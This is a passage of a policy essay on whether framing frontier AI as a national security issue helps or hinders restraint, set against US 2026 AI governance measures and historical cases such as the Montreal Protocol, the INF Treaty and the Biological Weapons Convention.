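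That same day Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out its four layers:

- Companies monitor what their models can do during training and after release, and make sure that the models do not break into computer systems.
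- An internal team checks that these controls work.
- An outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives both sets of findings and sees that someone fixes the problems.

The companies choose their own auditors, and the Accord prescribes no single testing method. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." This fairly describes how little the government can enforce, although some of these companies had not accepted an outside auditor before.

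Clayton was at the White House that day. According to The Tribune's *Inaugurating the era of Super Intelligence*, he told reporters that the participants agreed on one national security point, that American leadership in AI matters most. On that view, the security risk is that the United States falls behind, whereas the Accord addresses the risk that models get out of control.

### The Super Intelligence Force

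Five days later, on 4 October, Trump put Clayton in charge of the new Super Intelligence Force. Trump said its purpose is to keep America in the lead and protect the interests of all Americans. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press story, adds that the Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and will consult consumers, religious organizations and AI companies, among others.

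Early reports differed on who led the task force. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) named Clayton and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), as joint heads. *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* (Hindustan Times) describes a charter that makes Clayton the chair and Ferguson one of three vice chairs. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are also members.

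The Force held its first formal meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter, which gives it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* lists three committees, each under a vice chair:

- **Reporting and response:** Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of technology, is to develop ways for AI companies to warn the government about breaches, hacks and attempts to get round a model's safeguards.
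- **Critical infrastructure:** Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, leads this committee.
- **Law enforcement and responsibility:** Ferguson leads this one, and Clayton has said that any enforcement would come from the FTC or the Justice Department.

Questions about jobs go to the Labor Department. The White House AI task force also commissioned a study of AI risks from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists the study's subjects as cybersecurity and infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models.

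Judging by its membership, the Force is a mixed body led by an intelligence chief. Clayton is unusual in that role. He is a lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, in Trump's first term, and he has pointed to that agency and the Federal Reserve as models for managing AI risk. The Accord, which he and the national cyber director must now put into practice, closely resembles the rules for company accounts, with their internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. Trump may have chosen him for his regulatory experience rather than because he oversees the intelligence agencies. If so, the appointment reflects Trump's confidence in Clayton more than the standing of his office.

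Gold (2026) reported in *The national intelligence chief steering AI* that the Force was concentrating on using existing law to make companies behave responsibly. In an interview covered in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, Kupor cited product liability and corporate responsibility, and warned against slowing development because adversaries would continue theirs. He also wanted the government to be able to verify companies' claims independently. Under its charter, the Force is to consider whether companies should have a new legal duty to report security breaches and attempts to bypass their safeguards.

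### Prosecutors, deadlines and a new Congress

The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November, two days after the congressional elections, based on a memorandum dated 13 October. According to the National Law Review, two senior Justice Department officials lead it, and the FBI and the department's National Security Division are represented on it. The task force coordinates criminal and civil cases, recommends enforcement priorities and acts as the department's contact with Clayton's Force. It can also ask prosecutors to notify it before they open an investigation or bring charges in AI matters.

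The memorandum is more explicit about enemies than the September order was. It directs the task force to guard American leadership against misuse of AI by foreign states, state-sponsored groups and international criminal organizations. But it also covers ordinary fraud and requests advice on laws that promote AI "without burdensome regulation". The task force absorbs an earlier AI unit that the attorney general announced in January 2026. This was apparently the unit whose creation Trump had ordered a month before, in *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), to challenge state AI laws in court. The same Justice Department body can therefore pursue foreign hackers and sue states such as California over their AI laws.

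By early December the government was setting dates for the Accord. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, a Czech news report of 4 December, said the Force had met the companies, which promised to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The independent committees are to meet by 31 January 2027. Missing these dates would break a promise to the president, who calls the Accord morally binding, but not a law.

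A statute would take longer. The Congress elected in November 2026 starts work in January 2027, about six weeks before the Force's 120 days end. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has already objected that the Force lacks a lasting strategy with authority from Congress.

### What the wording of documents shows

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, whose study of American texts supplied the scheme of threats and risks, tried to measure the same shift in official language. They tagged passages in 25 texts with 30 codes, some drawn from theory and others added after an initial reading. They counted how often each code appeared and which ones appeared together. "Security" was the most common code, with 1,367 uses, followed by "risk" with 1,135. "Militarization" (575) was used more often than "regulation" (457), and "adversary" was used 255 times.

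In Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's main comparison, "militarization" made up 10.67% of codings in the National Security Commission's report and far less in Biden's 2023 order, where "regulation" was much more prominent. The commission's report also mentions China 696 times. The researchers conclude that an institution's mandate shapes how it talks about AI, with security bodies emphasizing threats and civilian departments emphasizing risks.

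Another of their results makes this harder to accept. The Congressional Research Service writes neutral briefings for members of Congress and has no defence mission, yet "militarization" made up 43.7% of codings in its 2020 report *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, about four times the commission's share. A document's subject may therefore explain its vocabulary at least as well as the institution behind it does. An executive order also consists largely of instructions to agencies, so it will contain more about regulation than an advisory report will, whoever signs it.

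The corpus is too small to separate these explanations. Each side of the main comparison rests on one document, and the two were written four years apart under different presidents. The commission's text is its interim report of November 2019, not the final one of 2021. The article reports no check that a second person coding the same passages would have reached similar figures. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells noticed that threat language was more common in texts from Trump's first term and risk language in those from Biden's, but they call this inconclusive, partly because one of Trump's orders from 2020 reads more like risk management. Their texts stop in 2024, so the study does not cover Trump's second term.

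### China and the European Union

A larger comparison, Guo and Zhang's *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), finds little military language in American AI policy. It covers official texts on AI from the United States, the European Union and China for 2023 to 2025. Guo and Zhang used software that linked two terms if they appeared within about 15 words of each other more often than chance would predict. They then ranked terms by their links and separately examined which words appeared near "safety".

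| Texts from | Best-connected terms | Words most closely tied to "safety" |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Risk, AI, right | Robustness, reliability |
| European Union | High risk, AI system, right | Health, security |
| China | Safety/security, AI, model | Stability, testing |

In a second ranking, which gives extra weight to links with other well-connected terms, the top American words were education, employment, finance, justice and health. No military term or foreign country reached the top five of either list.

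This is moderate evidence against the idea that security language had taken over American policy by 2025, because the American texts include Biden's 2023 order, which Trump revoked, and the period studied ends before the NSA received its new role. Guo and Zhang also assume that all three governments have securitized AI, although their own American and European rankings look more like risk management, with a good deal of ordinary regulation. Their more useful finding is that the three governments mean different things by the same words. "Safety" is closest to engineering quality in the American texts, to product rules in the European ones and to social order in the Chinese ones.

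The Chinese result comes partly from the language. *Anquan* means both safety and security, so a Chinese official can use the word about AI without specifying whether the concern is a faulty product or a threat to the state. Jinghan Zeng argues in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021) that the central government presents AI as a security matter to mobilize local governments, companies and researchers. He traces this to old anxieties about technological weakness and to the Communist Party's concern about keeping power, and warns that an inward-looking policy could hold back Chinese AI.

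If Zeng is right, security talk about AI in China mainly serves to speed up development. The government has still regulated AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, led the drafting of the 2023 rules for public chatbots and similar services, and other ministries, including the police ministry, signed them. Securitization, understood as a break from open debate and routine law, is harder to detect in a country where the ruling party can override both at any time.

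The European Union is the strongest counterexample to a general shift of AI policy towards security agencies. Daniel Mügge, in *The securitization of the EU's digital tech regulation* (2023), examines how geopolitical rivalry has entered European arguments about digital rules. Yet the European Parliament and the member governments passed the AI Act in 2024 through the ordinary EU legislative procedure, largely as an internal market measure. The Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and the European Commission, a civilian body, supervises the most capable general-purpose models. Security arguments can therefore become more common without changing which institutions make the rules.

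### Whether this counts as securitization

The answer for the United States is mixed when the claim, the public's consent and the measures are considered separately. The claim is weaker than the choice of agencies would suggest. In the June order, Trump wrote about external threats and adversaries who steal American technology, but he did not present AI as a danger to the country's survival. When he announced the Force in September, he presented AI as promising, and wrote of leadership and improving Americans' lives. An audience cannot accept a claim of existential threat that nobody has made, so these texts are at most partial securitizing moves under the Copenhagen School's definition.

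There is also little sign of consent. Congress has not voted on the NSA's new role or on the Force. The June scheme and the Accord are voluntary and would fail if developers refused to take part, which makes the companies the "enabling audience" and perhaps the most important one. So far they have agreed, though they may simply prefer a month of access over a licence requirement.

The measures are the best evidence of a change. Floyd considers it extraordinary for security agencies in a democracy to take on an issue they have not dealt with before, and the NSA had no earlier role in deciding which commercial AI models deserve special treatment. The June order also passes her wider test, since it identifies a threat from AI-enabled hacking, changes what agencies do and justifies the change by that threat. Clayton's appointment is a doubtful case, because Trump did not cite a specific threat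 when he made it. Neither the order nor the appointment meets Salter's stricter test, which requires public debate and new executive powers.

The Paris School's emphasis on routine work fits the American case better than either test. Michael's committee is designing the channel through which AI companies will report break-ins and escapes from their safeguards. If companies routinely send these warnings to a Pentagon official, defence officials will know more about failures in frontier AI than anyone at the FTC, and the rest of the government will depend on them for advice. This could happen without a president declaring an emergency. In 1987, by comparison, NASA and the EPA held most of the government's knowledge about ozone, and the Pentagon's requests concerned a few chemicals it needed.

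A takeover of AI policy by defence and intelligence agencies would also have to include the states, which have passed AI laws through their normal legislative process. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for example, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office. Trump is opposing such laws mainly through civil lawsuits and a threat to withhold some federal broadband money, and the Justice and Commerce departments are in charge of these efforts. If the lawsuits succeed, more of AI policy will depend on federal bodies, and the NSA's share of it will matter more.

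The two most prominent security roles also differ in how long they will last. The Force expires after 120 days unless Trump extends it, and it depends heavily on Clayton. The NSA's authority over the threshold has no end date, and the agency is building a permanent testing process around it.

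## The view that security framing works against restraint

In 1995 Marc Levy, who taught politics at Princeton, suggested that the United States dealt with ozone depletion so well partly because people did not see it as a security problem. His article *Is the Environment a National Security Issue?* answered writers such as Norman Myers, who wanted governments to take environmental damage as seriously as war. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *A Greening of National Security?*, Levy thought people saw ozone depletion as a "public health and chemical hazard problem" instead. He offered this framing as one possible cause among several, and did not claim that a security framing would have made the Montreal Protocol fail.

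Levy objected to the security label even for a problem that might deserve it. He considered ozone depletion and catastrophic global warming the two environmental problems that come closest to threatening American security directly. Acid rain, by contrast, mostly harms things like trees and sport fishing, which he did not count as vital. In *Environment and Security* (1995–96), a published exchange with Levy, Thomas Homer-Dixon agreed about ozone and climate but thought neither was a near-term threat.

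His first reason was that calling ozone depletion a security threat would not change the analysis of the problem or the remedy. His second was that it might draw the attention of Congress and the public to the cost of acting as well as to the danger, and so make action harder. His third was that the public is a poor judge of which environmental risks are serious, as a 1987 EPA study found. If the public saw every international environmental problem as a security matter, it could push officials towards the wrong problems.

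The records from 1987 support Levy's description of the framing. American officials argued about skin cancer, the cost of substitutes and voting rules. They also accepted costs before the science was settled. Benedick (2005) told a Senate committee that the Protocol imposed substantial short-term costs to protect people against "speculative future dangers."

But the same records count against Levy's worry about costs, since they show that the close attention Reagan's economists paid to costs helped the treaty. Attention to costs hinders restraint only when the costs are high. They may well be high for frontier AI, where holding back could mean giving up a great deal of money and useful research, so Levy's warning may apply better to AI than it did to CFCs.

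### Deudney on enemies and military institutions

The political scientist Daniel Deudney had already made a broader case in the journal *Millennium* in 1990, and he published a shorter version in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1991. He accepted that the security label could be useful if environmental damage resembled organized violence, but he argued that it does not, for four reasons. The table applies his contrasts to both technologies. The AI entries extend his argument, which was about pollution.

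| Deudney's contrast | CFCs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Security concerns violence, and most things that kill people, such as disease and accidents, are not violence | Skin cancer and cataracts | Attackers can use it for violence, but it can also cause accidents |
| Environmental harm ignores borders, and the people who cause it often live among its victims | Every producing country harms itself and everyone else | Loss of control could harm the developer's own country, while a cyberattack has a chosen target |
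| Violence is deliberate, and pollution is a side effect | A side effect of products such as spray cans | Misuse is deliberate, and loss of control is not |
| Armies are secretive and specialized, while cleaning up pollution involves nearly everyone | Manufacturers had to change products as ordinary as egg cartons | A few secretive companies build the models with scarce, expensive equipment |

Deudney's account of pollution fits CFCs closely but AI only in part, so it is harder to argue that treating AI as a security matter is simply a category mistake. A model that can break into a power grid, for example, is a proper concern for people whose job is to stop attacks.

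His warning about nationalism does not depend on that comparison. He argued that national feeling is powerful largely because it draws on memories of conflict with outsiders. People who appeal to it to protect the environment will bring "us against them" thinking to a field where "we" are the enemy. Americans might come to resent deforestation in Brazil more than they regret their own, which would make international agreements harder to reach. This worry is stronger for AI, because the United States already has a rival in the field and its officials talk about that rival.

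Deudney also doubted that emergencies produce good policy. People will make sacrifices in a crisis, but only briefly, and they expect it to end. The energy crisis of the 1970s led the United States to adopt convoluted price controls and a synthetic fuels programme that he called a white elephant. Restraint on a technology may have to last for decades, as the limits on CFCs have, and a government cannot keep its citizens alarmed for that long.

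The use of CFCs by the military and its contractors gives some support to his point about secrecy. CPEO, an environmental oversight group, listed the 100 American plants that reported the largest releases of the solvent CFC-113 in 1989. They included 26 major defence contractor plants and three nuclear weapons plants, which together accounted for 29.5% of the releases. The Pentagon reported using over 5.75 million pounds more, but its individual facilities did not have to report what they released. Much of civilian industry also followed military specifications, so the Pentagon's practices affected firms that never sold it anything. This is modest evidence, because a civilian owner might have had the same trouble replacing the solvent.

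His fear that armies would take over environmental policy looks exaggerated in hindsight. Congress did adopt a $200 million plan to use military facilities for environmental monitoring and research. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, later complained that the Pentagon and the CIA had taken up "environmental security" to justify their budgets after the Cold War, but it also described their practical work as fairly limited. Security agencies can take up a subject without controlling it, especially when the subject has little to do with their main work.

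### Wæver's case for less security

Wæver summed up his preference for desecuritization in the slogan "less security, more politics!" He thought security and insecurity had a great deal in common, although most people assume that they are opposites and that a country should want as much security as possible. In both conditions people believe they face a threat, and the only difference is whether they have a response to it. Wæver thought it was better if nobody needed to think about the matter as a threat at all.

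Wæver's main example is détente, the easing of tension between the Soviet bloc and the West from the 1960s onwards. Communist governments in Eastern Europe treated contact with Western society as a danger to their survival, which gave them an excuse to suppress it. West German leaders such as Willy Brandt tried to remove that excuse by accepting the existing order in Europe, so that Eastern governments would feel safer and allow more ordinary politics. Wæver claimed only that this policy arguably softened the regimes in a way that later made change possible, not that it brought down communism in 1989.

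Détente is better evidence for this view than ozone in one respect, because the two sides were armed rivals. But nuclear weapons had already made it almost impossible for either side to change the borders by force, so neither gave up much by softening its rhetoric. The United States and China have not reached such a stalemate in AI, and each can still hope to pull ahead.

Wæver also explained why security framing tends to lead to escalation. He drew on the idea of Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, that a contest of wills has its own logic. A government enters a war for a political purpose, but once it is fighting it has to try to win, and each side uses everything it has. Wæver thought the same logic could spread to disputes that involve no fighting. It mostly doesn't apply to pollution, because those who emit CFCs aren't trying to defeat anyone by doing so.

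### From an adversary to a race

Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh applied a similar argument to AI in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They distinguished the risks of an actual race from the risks of talking about one, and warned that both could lead developers to cut corners on safety.

On this view, security framing discourages restraint because it makes delay look like help to an adversary. An official who presents AI as a national security problem has to say whom the nation should fear, and in American documents the answer is usually China. A company that spends three extra months testing a model for its customers' sake loses three months of sales, but if the country is in a race, the same delay also looks like an advantage for the other side. Restraint consists largely of delay, since holding back a release, testing a model for longer and pausing a training run all take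 time.

Kupor, of the Super Intelligence Force, made this argument when he warned that adversaries would not slow down, and Clayton's emphasis on American leadership is consistent with it. Security framing can work against restraint even if neither man is hostile to safety, because an official can sincerely want more testing and still think it too dangerous to wait.

A false belief can also start the chain. If Washington thinks Beijing is racing, it will speed up, and Beijing may speed up in response. ÓhÉigeartaigh returned to this danger in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), which questioned whether China was racing to build superintelligence and warned that American talk of a race could help cause one.

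Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue that governments that securitize AI at the national level are likely to militarize it, spend more on the competition, act less cautiously and find international agreements harder to reach. At the extreme, they suggest, a country that feared losing might attack a rival's data centres before the rival finished a transformative system. They base these predictions partly on other researchers' simulations of AI races, so the predictions show that these outcomes are plausible rather than that they have happened.

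The ozone case shows that governments can resist delay without any security frame. The Interior Department demanded that Europe and Japan catch up first, an argument about trade competition, and Reagan rejected it. Someone who thinks security framing works against restraint can reply that the stakes were lower. A country can measure lost CFC sales and recover from them, which limits what it will do to avoid them. That limit disappears when a country believes its survival is at stake, so it matters whether officials talk about AI as an industry or as a threat.

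### Risk management within ordinary policy

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells recommend treating AI as a risk that governments manage through their normal institutions, and in the long run as an ordinary subject of policy. They point out that much restraint doesn't require an emergency. Nobody had to name an enemy to justify Biden's 2023 order, which required developers of models above a certain threshold to report on their training and test results, or the similar rules that drug makers and aircraft manufacturers have long worked under.

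They think risk management has problems too. Talking constantly about risk can make insecurity feel permanent and encourage people to police themselves. Risk management also needs common, transparent ways of measuring risk and some trust between countries, and rivalry makes both hard to get.

Their account also allows a role for security agencies. A government worried about terrorists might require developers to limit what their models can do in biology, which would protect people in other countries too. Stronger protection for the files that contain a trained model might begin as a way to stop Chinese copying but also keep the model from criminals. In cases like these, security framing does not work against restraint, because slowing the spread of a dangerous capability serves the security purpose. A careful version of the view therefore applies to rivalry between states, and not necessarily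 to every mention of security.

### What one success can prove

Critics can use Levy's own standards against his claim about ozone. In *Time for a Third Wave of Environment and Security Scholarship?* (1995), he criticized researchers who studied only places with both environmental damage and violent conflict. He wrote that they should have compared societies with similar damage but different amounts of violence, because otherwise they could not tell when the damage mattered. Ozone has the same weakness as evidence, because it is a single problem that governments kept out of the security frame and largely solved. It is not direct evidence of what would have happened if the Pentagon had been in charge.

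Homer-Dixon's reply to Levy offers a partial defence. He argued that early research should start with cases where the suspected cause seems to be at work, trace the steps, and leave harder comparisons for later. This is reasonable, but tracing the steps in 1987 gives Levy little support. Reagan settled disputes about trade, fairness and the timing of cuts, not framing. The Defense Department, the agency most likely to frame the issue as one of security, made only narrow requests.

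Ozone depletion may itself have been framed as a security issue. Hough's *Ecological Security* treats it as a clear case for human security, which puts the safety of people ahead of that of states. He thinks the threat of cataracts and skin cancer was key to moving environmental change up the international agenda. *Ecological Security* also argues, against critics like Deudney, that securitization need not mean militarization. On this reading, Levy's "public health" frame was a security frame with people as the referent object. That stretches the Copenhagen School's definition, because the negotiators asked for no emergency powers. But it suggests that the absence of an enemy helped ozone policy and that fear of the danger itself did no harm.

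Another objection is that governments have failed to solve many environmental problems that they did not frame as security issues, such as soil erosion and species loss. These failures show that ordinary politics does not guarantee success, but they are compatible with the view, which requires only that a security frame lowers the odds of success.

American policy in the 1990s is a more awkward case for both sides. President Clinton's national security strategies of 1994 and 1995, which the Wilson Center excerpted in the same publication as Levy's essay, listed ozone depletion and climate change among the risks serious enough to endanger international stability. Governments still phased out CFCs, but American greenhouse gas emissions rose despite the cuts promised in the same documents. A few paragraphs in a strategy document seem to have done little to help or hinder restraint, most likely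 because Clinton named no rival and no security agency took over the work, so the chain from security framing to weaker restraint never started.

### Whether ordinary politics is fast enough

The most serious objection is that if AI becomes dangerous within a few years, a slow and open process may finish only after the damage is done. Thirteen years passed between the first paper on CFCs and the Montreal Protocol, a delay that harmed the ozone layer but was tolerable. The European Union took about three years to pass its AI Act by ordinary procedure, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models halfway through because ChatGPT had appeared.

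Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells concede that securitization would probably have to come before a government or an international agency could register, monitor and control every AI system above a certain capability. The approach they recommend may therefore be unable to achieve the strictest form of restraint. Someone who thinks only strict controls are enough has a good reason to reject their view.

Defenders of the view can reply that emergencies speed up whatever the government already wants. In 2024, for example, the commission that advises Congress on China asked for a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence faster. Trump's order of June 2026 is more mixed evidence. It came quickly and cites foreign adversaries, but the final version was weaker than the draft, which fits the claim that rivalry weakens restraint. However, it still includes a voluntary early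 look for officials, which is slightly more restraint than the view predicts.

The reply is a good argument against expecting a security frame to bring strict controls by itself, but it does not show that ordinary politics can bring them in time. The view's only good answer on timing is that drug regulators already keep products off the market without declaring an emergency, which they can do because legislatures gave them the power years in advance.

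### Evidence that would refute the view

The clearest evidence against this view would be a government that calls a rival a threat to its survival and still accepts a binding limit on its own frontier AI. Cold War arms control is the obvious precedent, and people who favour a role for security agencies rely on it. One such limit on AI would not settle the question, because security framing could make restraint less likely without making it impossible. Several, in countries where civilian agencies had tried and failed to get them, would be very hard to reconcile with the view.

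Comparisons between similar countries would be more informative than another success story. If the view is right, governments that mostly talk about rivals will accept shorter delays and weaker limits than governments that have similar AI industries but mostly talk about accidents. If the two groups behave alike, the framing has little effect. Survey experiments can test part of the mechanism by measuring whether people who read about a foreign rival become less willing to support limits.

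The Super Intelligence Force will provide a small test of this view when its term ends in February 2027. Because an intelligence chief chairs the force, the view should be most accurate in this case. If the force recommends a compulsory waiting period before companies release their strongest models, the view will have failed. A recommendation for faster reporting of break-ins, without a waiting period, would fit the view, but it would also fit the simpler explanation that the companies did not want to wait.

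## The view that security agencies bring authority and money that restraint needs

A compulsory waiting period for powerful AI models would achieve little if a foreign intelligence service copied one in the meantime. People who want security agencies to have a large role in AI policy often start from problems like this. They can agree that environment officials handled CFCs well and still argue that frontier AI needs protection against theft, expertise on weapons and cyberattack, secret intelligence, and direct access to heads of government, which ozone policy mostly did without.

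### Why CFC control needed no spies

The argument about theft is the most convincing. A trained AI model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights. Someone who copies the file can run the model on other computers and remove its safeguards, so a company that withholds a dangerous model cannot restrain anyone who has already stolen it. Few companies can keep out a determined foreign intelligence service on their own, and counterintelligence agencies specialize in studying such services. Prosecutors, including the Justice Department's new task force, are less useful here because a prosecution comes too late to get a copied file back.

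CFCs posed no comparable problem. Chemists had published the basic method of making them decades earlier, and a thief would still have needed a chemical plant. Smugglers traded in CFCs in the 1990s, after rich countries had banned most new production, but customs officers and prosecutors could deal with the smuggling.

Testing AI also takes unusual knowledge. To judge whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, a tester has to know which steps defeat most people who try, and governments keep some of that knowledge secret. Egan, Michaels and Withers, in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, argue that AI companies lack both the national security expertise and the commercial incentives to manage such risks. Security agencies and AI companies have practised together at least once, in June 2024, when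 the FBI, the NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence joined Microsoft, OpenAI and Palantir in a simulated AI incident.

A government that limits its own AI will also want to know whether its rivals are doing the same. Outsiders cannot easily tell what a data centre is computing, so intelligence services may be the only ones who can find out. CFCs were much easier to track. A small number of companies made them, and DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's output, so governments could count the tonnes. The Montreal Protocol defines a country's consumption as its production plus imports minus exports, and gives more weight to chemicals that destroy more ozone. Scientists could check the reported totals by measuring CFCs in the atmosphere. In 2018 researchers found that emissions of CFC-11 were rising again, years after production should have stopped, and later measurements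 traced much of the rise to eastern China.

Some cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals were cheap, as EPA had found, and chemical companies were developing substitutes to sell for most of the remaining uses. No substitute for a frontier model does the same work without the same dangers. Holding back a model therefore costs its developer more, so someone needs the authority to require it.

On this view, the authority that restraint needs has to come from the top of government. The Super Intelligence Force has access to Trump, and its report is to cover standards for advanced models. But Hindustan Times reports that it is also to cover the consequences of excessive regulation, so access to the president does not determine what officials will ask him for.

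A place in a security department does not guarantee power over companies either. The Cyber Safety Review Board, part of the Department of Homeland Security, investigated how Chinese state-backed hackers got into US government email through Microsoft's systems in 2023. Egan and colleagues recount that the board called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate". But it could not compel anyone to hand over evidence, and companies became reluctant to share information when it investigated Chinese break-ins at telecommunications firms. By early 2025 the Trump administration had dismissed its members. Egan and colleagues propose a similar board for AI, with full-time members and subpoena power. That power would give the board its authority, and Congress could just as easily grant it to a civilian body.

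### Two treaties in 1987

The Reagan administration signed both the Montreal Protocol and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty with the Soviet Union in the last four months of 1987. The INF Treaty is the best evidence that security officials will agree to limits.

| | Montreal Protocol | INF Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | 16 September 1987 | 8 December 1987 |
| American negotiators | The State Department's environment bureau, with EPA | Diplomats and arms control officials, with Defense Department and military representatives |
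| What it limited | Production and consumption of five CFCs and three halons | All American and Soviet ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km |
| How far it went | A freeze, then cuts of about half in CFCs, with a full phase-out added later | Complete elimination, with 2,692 missiles destroyed by 1991 |
| Verification | Annual reports from governments | Inspections on site, exchanges of data and satellites |
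| How long it lasted | In force since 1989, and stricter now than in 1987 | In force from 1988 to 2019 |

The Pentagon supplied the idea behind the missile treaty. Richard Perle, an assistant defence secretary who distrusted arms control, championed the "zero option", under which the United States would put no new missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped the ones it already had. Reagan proposed it in 1981. Critics suspected that Perle wanted Moscow to refuse. Moscow did refuse, the talks collapsed in 1983 and the United States deployed its missiles, but Mikhail Gorbachev later accepted a wider version of the deal, which became the treaty.

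Inspection depended on the Pentagon too. In January 1988 it set up an On-Site Inspection Agency. American inspectors then kept a permanent watch at the gates of a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. An environment agency would have struggled to do this. If a limit on AI ever requires inspectors inside a rival's data centres, it will be hard to do without people who have this experience.

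The INF Treaty is strong evidence against the view that a security frame always works against restraint. Reagan regarded the Soviet Union as a mortal threat and still accepted a binding limit on American weapons. But he got good terms, since the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and both countries kept thousands of other nuclear weapons, including missiles of similar range on ships and aircraft. A president would find it much harder to accept a limit on the best AI models if he believed those models would determine which country led the world.

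The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty had stricter verification than the Montreal Protocol but did not last as long. The United States accused Russia of building a cruise missile that violated the treaty, and President Trump withdrew in 2019, also objecting that the treaty did not bind China. The Montreal Protocol now binds every member of the United Nations, which makes it much harder for a country to object that a competitor is free to keep producing ozone-depleting chemicals.

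### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon unilaterally renounced biological weapons. The decision followed a National Security Council review that his defence secretary, Melvin Laird, had pressed for. The security agencies disagreed among themselves. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the option of using such weapons, but Nixon sided with the officials who favoured giving them up. The weapons were unpredictable in battle, the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and poorer countries might learn from American research how to kill on a large scale cheaply.

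The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 turned this into a general ban on developing, producing and stockpiling the weapons. It has no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its secret programme, much of it inside a nominally civilian organization called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the military cause only in 1992. American intelligence had suspected a weapons accident within about a year, but the size of the programme became clear only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

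The American half of this story supports the view, at least for weapons that officials consider of limited use. But Soviet security officials treated American restraint as an opportunity, and the United States, despite its access to secret intelligence, did not expose them for more than a decade. This is more worrying for AI than anything in the history of the missile treaty, because a data centre that trains a dangerous model can look much like one that answers customers' questions, just as a weapons plant can look much like a vaccine plant.

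### Where the money goes

Supporters of this view also note that the civilian bodies that test AI are small. Egan and colleagues trace CAISI's budget to a sum of up to $10 million for fiscal 2024, which Congress in effect repeated the next year. CAISI's predecessor also received $10 million in July 2024 from a government technology fund that agencies usually have to repay within five years. For fiscal 2026, Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill* records an instruction from Congress to spend at least $55 million on AI at the standards institute that houses CAISI, but ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) put CAISI's own allocation at $10 million a year in November, about one-eighth of what UK AISI receives.

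The British figures come from DSIT (2025), the science department that runs the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The institute reports more than 100 technical staff. The table compares these sums with the Pentagon's budget request and with the ozone regime's Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra costs that developing countries face in giving up ozone-depleting substances.

| Recipient | Amount | Period | What the money is for |
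|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | About $10 million a year | Fiscal 2024 to 2026 | Testing and standards |
| UK AISI | £66 million, then £60 million a year | 2025/26, then to 2029/30 | Testing and safety research |
| Multilateral Fund, at the start | $160 million, with more if China and India joined | 1991 to 1993 | Replacing ozone-depleting substances |
| Multilateral Fund, now | $965 million | 2024 to 2026 | The same, and replacing some of the warming gases that succeeded them |
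| Pentagon AI infrastructure | $46 billion (requested) | Several years from fiscal 2027 | Military use |
| Pentagon drone programme | $53.6 billion (requested) | Several years from fiscal 2027 | Military use |
| Pentagon cyber operations and defence | Over $20 billion (requested) | Fiscal 2027 | Military use, and protecting military systems |

The Pentagon figures are easy to misread. MeriTalk's total of $58.5 billion for AI and joint command systems includes the $46 billion. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) gives no separate total for AI and instead lists drones, other autonomous systems and cyber. Most of the increase in drone money is for one small office, the Defense Autonomous Working Group. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reports that the group's funding would rise from $225.9 million to $54.6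 billion in a single year.

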